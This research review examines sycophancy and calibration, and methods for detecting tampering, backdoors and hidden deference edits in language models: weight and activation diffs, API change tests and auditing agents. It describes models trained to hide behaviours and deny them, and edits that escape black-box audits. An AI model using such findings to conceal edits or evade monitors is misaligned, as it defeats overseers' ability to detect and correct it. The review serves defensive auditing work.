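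After recalibration, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042 and the original had 0.060, so the sycophantic model was better calibrated on this measure. Sahoo instead emphasises the comparison with the neutral control, which had an ECE of 0.037, and concludes that sycophancy left damage that recalibration couldn't remove. The difference of 0.005 is too small to show that. The 800 questions are split into 11 bins of about 73 answers each, so even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in a bin would typically differ from its confidence by about 0.04 by chance. Both fine-tuned models therefore scored about as well as a perfectly calibrated model would.

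The ranking also depends on how many questions Sahoo used for fitting. With 30% or more instead of 20%, the sycophantic model ranked worst of the three. The experiment therefore cannot reliably show whether there is lasting damage.

### Calibration under user pressure

Most other research on deference and calibration tests models as their developers released them. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. On trivia questions, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities rose from 0.064 to 0.264 after one persuasive message. Across three sets of questions, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

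In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) ran a similar test with 195 trivia questions, challenging each answer and proposing a plausible wrong one. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and questions from TriviaQA, so their results should be comparable. The table shows the ECE before and after the user's message.

| Type of confidence | Zhang and colleagues | Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.230 → 0.411 |
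| Stated confidence | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.497 → 0.375 |
| P(True) | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.220 → 0.203 |

The studies agree only that token probabilities became less reliable. They used different prompts, persuasive messages and grading methods, any of which could explain why their other results differ. A developer who compares an edited model with published figures could easily mistake a difference in wording for an effect of the edit.

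The fall in Tran's figure for stated confidence isn't a real improvement, because the model's average stated confidence was about as far below its accuracy after the challenge as before. Confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Stated confidence did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73), but token probabilities became worse at it (AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63).

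ECE under pressure also depends heavily on how often the model gives in. Suppose the model's confidence is always 0.8. If persuasion lowers its accuracy from 75% to 50%, its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.30. If an anti-sycophancy edit keeps accuracy under pressure at 70%, ECE is only 0.10, even though the model's confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. An edit that makes the model more deferential would raise ECE by lowering accuracy under pressure.

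The Brier score has a similar problem, because it can improve when a model becomes less accurate. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked models to predict how conversations would end. When users always suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 points, depending on the model, but the Brier score improved by 7 to 10 points. The researchers had recalibrated the confidence for each type of user, and it is easy to predict the mistakes of a model that is nearly always wrong. A model that is right 10% of the time and always reports 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 has a worse score of 0.25.

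Models differ in how much a user's opinion affects their calibration. *AssertBench* (2025) reports that calibration error was lowest when the user presented a claim as true and highest when the user presented it as false. The gap was nearly 68 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 15 for Anthropic's models, so a result from one model family may not apply to another.

Recalibration on plain questions may not carry over to arguments with users. Zhang and colleagues tested Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a simple curve from raw confidence to accuracy, without giving it the conversation history. On Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, the method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 before a persuasive message and 0.264 after it. They then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations, using accuracy at each turn of the conversation as the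 target. The network's ECE was 0.050 before the message and 0.023 after it.

Sicilia and colleagues instead recalibrated the model's confidence using whether the user had suggested an answer and how sure the user seemed. On question-answering tasks where the user was always right, the adjusted confidence explained 13.1% of the variation in correctness, compared with 2.0% for ordinary Platt scaling. When the user was always wrong, it explained only slightly more than Platt scaling did, 7.3% compared with 6.5%.

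### Training that targets stated probabilities

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to resist a user's influence on the probabilities it states. They asked Llama-3.2-1B how likely an event was, how likely some evidence would be if the event happened or didn't, and how likely the event was given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines what the last answer should be. For example, if the model starts at 50% and considers the evidence twice as likely if the event happens than if it doesn't, it should move to 67%, whatever the user believes.

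Before training, attributing a belief to the user instead of a third person shifted the model's estimate enough to raise 50% to 76%. After supervised fine-tuning on the model's most consistent answers, the same change in attribution would raise 50% to only 53%, and after preference training, to 60%. The model's answers also followed Bayes' rule more closely.

This is good evidence that training can make a model's probabilities less deferential, but Atwell and colleagues measured whether those probabilities were consistent, not whether they were calibrated. A model that starts with a badly wrong probability can update it perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

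*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports that removing a model's refusals, a related edit, lowered average stated confidence by 0.008 in a Gemma model and raised it by 0.109 in a Qwen model. Fafuła did not measure whether either model became better or worse calibrated.

### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would use the same reinforcement learning method and prompts to train every copy of the model and vary only the reward. One copy would be rewarded for agreement, one for confident wording and one for both, as in Sahoo's experiment. A fourth would get random rewards, and a fifth would be rewarded for rejecting wrong suggestions and accepting right ones. Each training run would need to be repeated with several random seeds. Researchers would first have to confirm, with a better check than a list of words, that the agreement reward made the model agree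 more often.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a similar control for preference training, a sham copy trained on the same prompts as the anti-sycophancy copy but with the chosen and rejected responses randomly shuffled. Ma and colleagues used a different control, a copy trained only on the chosen responses with the same LoRA settings. Using both controls would separate the effect of the preference from the effects of the prompts and of imitating the responses. Neither study used its control to measure calibration.

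Every copy of the model should answer each question with no suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion, and with a wrong one. Researchers should record both token probabilities and stated confidence. They should also ask each copy to rate how likely each answer is to be correct on the same list, written before training. Training can't change whether those answers are correct, so any change in expected calibration error (ECE) would have to come from the model's confidence.

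Sahoo estimates that detecting a rise of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Judging by the width of the intervals, an unpaired test would need more than 70,000. A rise that small would rarely matter in practice, so researchers could set a margin of 0.02 in advance. An unpaired test could detect a rise of 0.02 with about 7,000 questions, half the number in the full MMLU test, and a paired test might need fewer.

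If agreement itself damages calibration, ECE on the fixed answers should rise with the agreement reward but not with the random one. If ECE rises only with the reward for confident wording, Sahoo's second reward is the more likely cause. If ECE stays the same on the fixed answers but rises when users make wrong suggestions, the model has mainly learned to go along with users' mistakes. Researchers should also fit a recalibration on the plain questions and apply it to the conversations with suggestions, to see whether a developer could correct the model's confidence without knowing what users will say.

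Sahoo has published the code, so an easy first step would be to repeat the original experiment without the reward for confident words, report how often the model agrees with wrong suggestions, and test it on all of MMLU.

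## Could capability loss reveal tampering?

An unexplained drop in a model's benchmark scores can justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence of tampering. Many edits cause no visible loss, and harmless fine-tuning sometimes causes a large one. An auditor can often detect a change more easily by comparing the model's outputs with those of a trusted original, although that comparison can't show why the model changed.

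The argument for using capability loss to detect tampering is that anyone who secretly trains a model to obey the wrong people has to alter weights the model also uses for maths, translation and other tasks. This would damage some of those abilities, and benchmarks could measure the damage. An unexplained fall in scores would therefore give an auditor reason to suspect hidden training.

Some official advice relies on similar reasoning. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. Operators who follow it monitor a system's accuracy continuously, attributing a slow decline to gradual changes in the incoming data and treating an abrupt, dramatic change as more likely to be an attack. However, an ordinary software update can also change a model's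 behaviour suddenly.

Capability loss can reveal tampering only if the edit causes a loss, that loss is larger than ordinary fine-tuning would cause, and the auditor has a valid baseline.

### Does tampering cause a visible loss?

An attacker would probably want to make a model more compliant, but researchers have published few capability scores for edits of that kind. Results from other edits to deference are mixed. Full fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 8.6 points on GSM8K but only 0.05 on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues' obedience training and Maiya and colleagues' training of a sycophantic persona both caused little or no loss. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA, which usually does less damage than full fine-tuning.

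Tampering might cause a loss on one benchmark and none on another, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which to check. Checking many benchmarks and looking at the worst result doesn't solve this, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Is the loss larger than ordinary fine-tuning causes?

Fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's capabilities. Qwen3-8B lost at least 12 points on MMLU when Zheng and colleagues trained it to imitate a larger model's answers. In the CapTrack experiments, fine-tuning on legal data cut the Llama models' multilingual scores by 29%. An auditor who saw only the scores would suspect these models more than the ones Zheng and colleagues successfully trained for obedience by reinforcement learning.

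Capability loss may not reveal even a deliberately harmful edit. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with a hidden harmful behaviour had about the same average benchmark scores as models given matching harmless training.

Even if tampering caused a slightly larger capability loss on average, the difference would be hard to use as a test because losses vary so much between individual fine-tunes.

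### An invented example

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 fine-tuned models, and attackers have tampered with 10 of them. Harmless fine-tunes lose 2 points on average and tampered ones lose 3. In both groups the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The platform sets its threshold so that it flags only 5% of harmless models:

threshold = 2 + 1.645 × 2 = 5.3 points

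A tampered model crosses this threshold only if it loses 2.3 points more than the average tampered model, and about 13% of them do. The platform should therefore expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampered** | 1.3 | 8.7 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only about one in 40 flagged models has been tampered with. The test misses most of the tampered models, and there are so many harmless ones that even a 5% error rate produces about 50 false alarms.

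A stricter threshold barely helps. If the platform flags only 1% of harmless models, it catches 3% of the tampered ones, and about one flag in 30 is right. Even if tampering lowered scores by 7 points on average, so that the platform caught 80% of tampered models at the original threshold, only one flag in seven would be right.

Longer benchmarks wouldn't help much either. They reduce measurement noise, but most of the 2-point spread in this example comes from real differences between fine-tunes, such as their data and learning rates. Knowing how each developer trained their model would help more, because the platform could then train several neutral controls with the same recipe and compare the suspect copy with them. If this cut both standard deviations to 0.5 points, the platform could catch 64% of tampered models at the same 5% false-alarm rate, and one flag in nine would be right. But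 it would have to pay for the extra training runs and trust the developer's description of the recipe.

A flag raises the probability of tampering by more when there are already grounds for suspicion. In the original example, a tampered model is about 2.5 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged. A flag therefore raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 2.5% for a model picked at random. If an intruder had broken into the training server and the auditor already put the probability at 30%, the same flag would raise it to about 52%.

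### What can the auditor compare the model with?

An auditor who has the reference model is in the best position to detect tampering, because they can give both models the same questions, with the same settings and scoring program, and compare the results with a paired test.

How an auditor should interpret a drop depends on what the supplier has told them. If the supplier says the model is unmodified, it can't attribute the drop to harmless fine-tuning, and the auditor only has to allow for variation between runs of the same model. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, changing the hardware or serving software flipped at most 2.8% of results. On 10,000 questions, that many flips would typically change accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so even a half-point drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

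The auditor doesn't need a drop in the score in this case. If 5% of the answers flipped but the gains and losses cancelled out, that would also be a sign that something had changed. And if the auditor has both sets of weights, comparing the files shows whether the model changed without any test questions.

If the supplier says it fine-tuned the model, the original is no longer a fair baseline. The auditor should compare the suspect copy with the version the supplier approved. If nobody saved that version, neutral controls are the next best choice.

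Capability loss is much harder to detect for an auditor who has only published scores. These rarely come with the model's answers to individual questions, so the auditor usually can't count how many answers flipped between right and wrong or run a paired test. On a test of 1,000 questions with scores near 70%, a drop of less than about 4 points could be due to chance.

A larger benchmark reduces that error but not the effect of using different prompts or scoring rules. Singh raised a model's GSM8K score by more than 25 points by changing the rule for extracting answers, and Shi and colleagues did so by changing the prompt. Nearly all the deference edits that researchers have measured caused smaller losses than that, so a lower score is weak evidence of tampering when an auditor can't reproduce the published test exactly.

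An auditor may have access only to an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a provider's computers. They can see the model's answers but not its weights, and the provider controls the system prompt and many of the settings. If the declared model's weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy for comparison. If the model is closed, they can only compare its answers with earlier ones from the same API. This comparison can show whether the model has changed since they started keeping records, but not whether someone altered it before then.

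### Does an API serve the declared model?

Several statistical tests look for any difference between an API's answers and those of the declared model, whether or not the answers have got worse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only text. They collect about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from the trusted model. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate:

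distance = (similarity within the trusted sample) + (similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (similarity between the samples)

For example, suppose two answers from the trusted model match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, before scaling. It would be close to zero if both samples came from the same model. The auditor repeats the calculation on two samples from the trusted model to find out how large a distance chance can produce.

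In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compression and watermarking (adding a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It also detected full fine-tuning. After one pass of training on 1,000 coding examples, Llama-3 8B's continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed enough for the test to detect the edit more than half the time. An auditor may therefore be able to detect an edit without knowing what it was about.

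When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (services offering a particular model) in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. But the distance between two models explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a programming test, so a model can change a great deal without getting much worse.

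Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that these can be used for a very cheap test. The test repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and averages the log probability of each candidate token. If the averages shift by more than chance would explain, the model or the system running it has changed.

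On 290 altered copies of five models, the log probability test scored 0.915 and a test based on 100 MMLU algebra questions scored 0.878. The scale runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and the gap was well within the margin of error. The main difference was cost, which for a year of hourly monitoring would be $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with MMLU.

The MMLU test adds up the size of the change in accuracy on each question, whether it is a gain or a loss. Like a count of flipped answers, it detects altered answers, and it could flag tampering even if average accuracy stayed the same. Its result therefore doesn't show that capability loss reveals tampering.

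All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA edits. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because it used the same very low learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times higher.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for the many APIs that return only text. The researchers look for prompts on which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness turned off, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other because of tiny variations in the computation. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

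They monitor five such prompts and sample each one three times. An unchanged model that splits evenly between two tokens would give the same token three times in a row on a quarter of the prompts, but on all five only about once in 1,000 tests. On a wider range of altered models, including ones with smaller changes, the method scored 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at a similar cost, and the MMLU test was poor at detecting fine-tuning.

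### Honest providers differ too

Such sensitive tests can raise false alarms, because honest providers may run the same model with different temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties, often without documenting them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that a difference in the software used to run a model can alone produce a false result in Gao and colleagues' test.

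*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this variation. The auditor uses the declared model to calculate how improbable each of the API's responses is. They then adjust the temperature in this calculation until the batch as a whole looks typical, and count the responses that are still highly improbable. To set the alarm threshold, they run the declared model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, find the count that would give a 5% false-alarm rate for each, and use the highest of these counts.

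With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When another model wrote a tenth of the responses, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, one of them by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the main comparisons once the researchers calibrated them to allow for the same legitimate configurations.

As in the invented example, when honest cases vary more, the threshold has to be higher, and the test misses more real changes. *API-TAIL* detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the declared model. The experiments didn't include fine-tuned copies of the declared model, which could be just as hard to distinguish from it.

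Passing an identity test does not prove that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports the results of Gao and colleagues' test on three unofficial resellers of well-known models. DeepSeek-Chat failed on nearly every combination of reseller and benchmark. A pass meant only that the test found no difference on those questions with that number of samples.

### Has the model changed, or has someone tampered with it?

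Most changes to a model have nothing to do with an attack. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, one of which was probably a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

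The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Its statistical test could show that the answers had changed, but not why. According to a public changelog, one change occurred because the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

A real loss of quality can also have a cause other than tampering. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's responses worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users would have seen an unexplained regression even though nobody had retrained the model.

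They also cite three incidents that year in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered users on the social network X under a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. None involved further training, but they show why an auditor needs more than outputs, since comparing answers might have revealed all three changes but not which ones were unauthorised.

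A capability score also doesn't show whether an edit made the model more or less deferential. Training Llama-2-13B to resist users lowered its GSM8K score, and an edit that made it obey them might lower the score by the same amount. The auditor has to test deference directly to learn which way it changed.

### When does a regression justify a closer look?

A capability loss deserves investigation when the auditor has tested both models under the same conditions, the loss is larger than chance can explain, and no declared change accounts for it. The case for investigating is strongest when the supplier says the model is unmodified, or when there is other evidence of an intrusion. If the supplier has declared a fine-tune, the auditor should investigate only if the loss is clearly larger than in neutral controls.

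The auditor should first look for an ordinary explanation by checking the prompt, the scoring program and the serving software, and by asking the supplier what changed and when. If none of that explains the drop, the next step is to test the model's deference and search the supplier's records for unauthorised training runs.

A model that shows no regression may still have been tampered with. In the invented example, passing the test lowers the chance of tampering only from 1% to 0.92%. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors who saw only a model's outputs had little success in detecting a narrow hidden loyalty. Knowing whom the model favoured helped, but detection rates remained low. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why an auditor needs more outputs to detect an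 edit when the edited model's KL divergence from the reference model is smaller.

An auditor who finds no capability loss should report which tests they ran and the smallest loss those tests could have detected, and should not certify that the model is free of tampering.

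## Do weights, activations and audits reveal tampering better?

Comparing a suspect model's weights or internal activity with those of its reference model can reveal much more about a secret edit than benchmark scores. However, researchers have tested these methods mainly on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on) and on training that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In the most detailed test on a deference edit, an auditing agent tried to find the edit by talking to the model, without a reference model for comparison. It succeeded in 17 of 64 runs, or in 41 when it could also read summaries of another program's conversations with the model.

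Most of these methods need more access than a capability test does. An auditor must have the files of both models to compare their weights or activations, so a customer who can only use an API can't do it. But an auditor who can make the comparison doesn't have to guess which ability the edit has damaged.

### Weight differences

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives billions of small numbers, which mean little by themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a way to extract the main changes. They start by subtracting each original matrix from the fine-tuned one:

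ΔW = W_tuned − W_original

They do this for two matrices in every layer, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the MLP block, because these write each block's results into the activations that later layers read. They then use singular value decomposition to split each difference into parts, with the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the input pattern v₁ occurs inside the model, the edit adds something in the output direction u₁, with strength σ₁. The leading output directions therefore show what the edit changed most. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 from each matrix, or 40 per layer. (Intruder dimensions, by contrast, come from decomposing the whole fine-tuned matrix.)

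The last step is to monitor the model's activations along these directions while people use it. For every token, the monitor measures how closely the activation aligns with each direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), and records the highest and lowest values that ordinary conversations produce. Suppose the values for one direction have stayed between −0.1 and 0.2 over thousands of conversations. If a new request pushes the value to 0.6, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range.

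False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more ordinary text. If it watches t directions and has seen n conversations, the chance that the next ordinary conversation sets a new record is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, which has 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower, because the limit assumes that no two directions set records in the same conversation.

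The monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to triggered requests when the backdoor came from full fine-tuning. For backdoors trained with LoRA, it flagged all of these responses in four of the five models and 67% in the fifth. False alarms stayed below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter. The monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of the models' responses about the forgotten subject and raised false alarms on at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

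These rates are per request rather than per model. A harmless fine-tune also has leading directions, so an unusual request could trigger a false alarm. The monitor may also work poorly for deference, because it flags activity that ordinary conversations don't produce, and users often disagree with chatbots in ordinary conversations.

The same directions can help an auditor describe a whole model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and looked at which conversations aligned most strongly with each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. Qwen then used emoji in 50% of answers where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. A capability benchmark would not detect this kind of habit. Deference is also a habit, so the method might reveal it, but Zhong and Raghunathan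 didn't try it on a model whose deference had been changed.

### Activation differences

An auditor can also compare what happens inside the two models as they read the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 passages that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the model's middle layer, they subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones at each of the first five tokens and averaged over all the passages:

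δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

Differences specific to a particular passage mostly cancel out, which leaves a constant shift. To interpret this shift, the researchers translated it into the words it makes more likely. They also added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its shift produced words such as "Culinary", and when the researchers enlarged it, a request for a joke led to text about a cake-baking method.

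Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. For specific details, the success rates were 30% and 1%. The 33 models had learned false facts, bad advice, a word-guessing game or a love of cats, and none had a deference edit.

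All 33 models had a narrow fine-tune and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the 91% figure doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about an untouched model.

The result probably doesn't carry over fully to ordinary training. Minder and colleagues argue that the shift is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent one subject all the time because every training example is about it. When they removed the shift, the models became worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, so the shift had caused a small capability loss in those two. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace, and training in a specialised field left a weaker one.

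The examples in a deference edit usually cover many subjects. They share a relationship between the assistant's reply and the user's opinion, and a passage of web text contains no user. The shift might still reflect a shared phrase. In the sycophancy dialogues of Chen and colleagues, for example, the assistant apologises whenever it corrects a wrong answer, so words such as "sorry" might appear. A researcher could easily check this on any existing model with a deference edit.

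### Traces of harmful training in checkpoint updates

In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, presented a method called TRACE that compares a suspect's weight changes with known examples. The auditor first trains reference copies of the original model. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and some learn ordinary tasks such as maths and coding. The average weight change of the first group is μ_C. The averages of the other two groups, combined equally, give μ_N. The auditor then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the suspect's own weight change:

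ΔW ≈ a·μ_C + b·μ_N, with a and b at least zero

The harmfulness score is a/(a + b). If the best match has a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, for example, the score is 0.75. The auditor never has to run the suspect model or see its training data.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 copies of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples. The score followed the share of harmful examples almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. They also used AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) to measure how well the score separates harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones.

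| Test | TRACE | Size of the weight change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the reference copies | 0.911 | 0.709 |
| Same prompts, with compliant answers or refusals | 0.988 | 0.744 |
| Harmful examples from a different dataset | 1.000 | 0.643 |
| New data throughout | 0.9998 | 0.704 |

Oddly, TRACE did worst on the data most like its references, which suggests that the four tests also differed in other ways. The second test is the most informative because the two copies in each pair were trained on the same prompts in the same order and differed only in how they learned to answer. The score must therefore reflect what the training taught the model to do, not merely its exposure to harmful requests.

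This edit is closer to deference than most backdoors are, since a model that complies with harmful requests is yielding to users. TRACE also worked on both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it detects only the kinds of training it has references for. On backdoors its AUROC was 0.232, so it usually rated backdoored copies as less harmful than clean ones. The AUROC rose to 0.721 when the references included backdoored copies.

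An auditor looking for a deference edit would probably need reference copies trained to defer more, others trained to defer less, and neutral controls. Four to eight copies of each kind were enough to detect harmful compliance. Bao and colleagues tested TRACE only on supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know whether it would detect obedience trained through reinforcement learning.

### Auditing agents

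A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has the training data and both the original and fine-tuned models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all of this to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read training examples, question both models and run tests, then gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, covering eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. The table shows the share of attacks that different versions of the agent detected at a 1% false alarm rate in audits of harmless models.

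| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data, tailored safety tests and a programming tool | 56.2% |

The agent could tailor its tests because it could see from the training data which unusual prompts the attacker had used. It could then put harmful requests to the model in the same form. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model can't do this.

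The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on allowing a 1% false alarm rate. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits of harmless models for each version of the agent, so 1% is a single false alarm. When they allowed none, detection fell to 6.2%. They got more reliable results by running ten simpler audits and having another agent review them, which detected 49.4% of the attacks without any false alarms.

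The agent did poorly on harmless fine-tunes that accidentally weakened a model's safeguards slightly. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The agent noticed this real side effect but wrongly rated the fine-tune as dangerous.

One of the eight attacks resembled a deference edit. It trained the model to adopt an "absolutely obedient" persona, using examples that were harmless in themselves. The agent worked out the purpose from the training data and confirmed it by questioning the model. But this attack was meant to get harmful answers, and the agent was looking for harm, so it might give a low risk score to a model that had only learned to agree with its users' mistakes.

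### A direct test on deference

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, "Defer-To-Users", is a deference edit that makes the model go along with users even when they are wrong. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with rank-64 LoRA on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained each model not to admit to it.

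An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the deference edit in 17 of 64 runs (27%). With summaries from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model and picks out the most worrying ones, it succeeded in 41 of 64 (64%). Deference often appears only after a user objects, which may be why longer conversations helped.

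Across all 14 behaviours, however, Petri's summaries lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. The best tool overall, in which a second model wrote many opening passages for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. They helped somewhat with models trained on documents but made little difference with models trained on conversations, which are the usual training data for deference edits. These tools examined only the suspect model, so their results don't show how well comparing it with a reference model would work.

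The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because every model had something to find. But some of the models had learned to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent often mistook this for sycophancy. An auditor who suspects a deference edit therefore needs to check whether the model gives in on matters of fact, since a model that is only enthusiastic can look similar.

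Sheshadri and colleagues also ran four instruction-following benchmarks on three of their other models, which kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on average. Thede and colleagues measured a larger loss in Llama models after harmless legal training.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

These methods are hard to rank from separate experiments because each team built its own models and measured success differently. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) ran the same tests on several forms of model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning) in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales and another that made it comply with harmful requests.

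Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high it placed a word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". The best method took the leading directions of the weight difference, as in *Watch the Weights*, and translated them into words, accounting for the effect of later layers. It placed such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the settings used versions of the backdoors designed to be harder to find, and on most of these the comparisons of activations and outputs did much worse. In further tests, the weight comparison also missed some backdoors, and no method found them all.

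The researchers chose the words in advance, so these rankings are not detection rates. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list without knowing that whales mattered. Deference might be even harder to recognise, because no single word identifies it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were false. In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, for example, words about refusal ranked high in the weight difference, but they ranked just as high in the control. The ranking reflected the presence of refusals in the training and was not evidence that a trigger switched them off. For the same reason, an auditor who finds words such as "agree" or "sorry" in a model's weight difference would need a neutral control before concluding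 that the model had become more deferential.

### Can a language model read the weights itself?

Some recent language models can find patterns in weights written out as text. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models and told it that one was poisoned. Astra, which couldn't run code, picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the original training. It was right in 7 of 10 runs when the examples came in a later fine-tune, which is closer to tampering. Guessing would get at least 7 right 17% of the time.

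In a harder test, Astra had to say which of two LoRA adapters was malicious. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases when the malicious adapter made the model lie or run a scam, but did no better than chance when the adapter contained a backdoor. It did not find the trigger or describe what the malicious model did in any of these experiments. This kind of reading could therefore serve as a first check on small models, but not as a way to learn what an edit was for.

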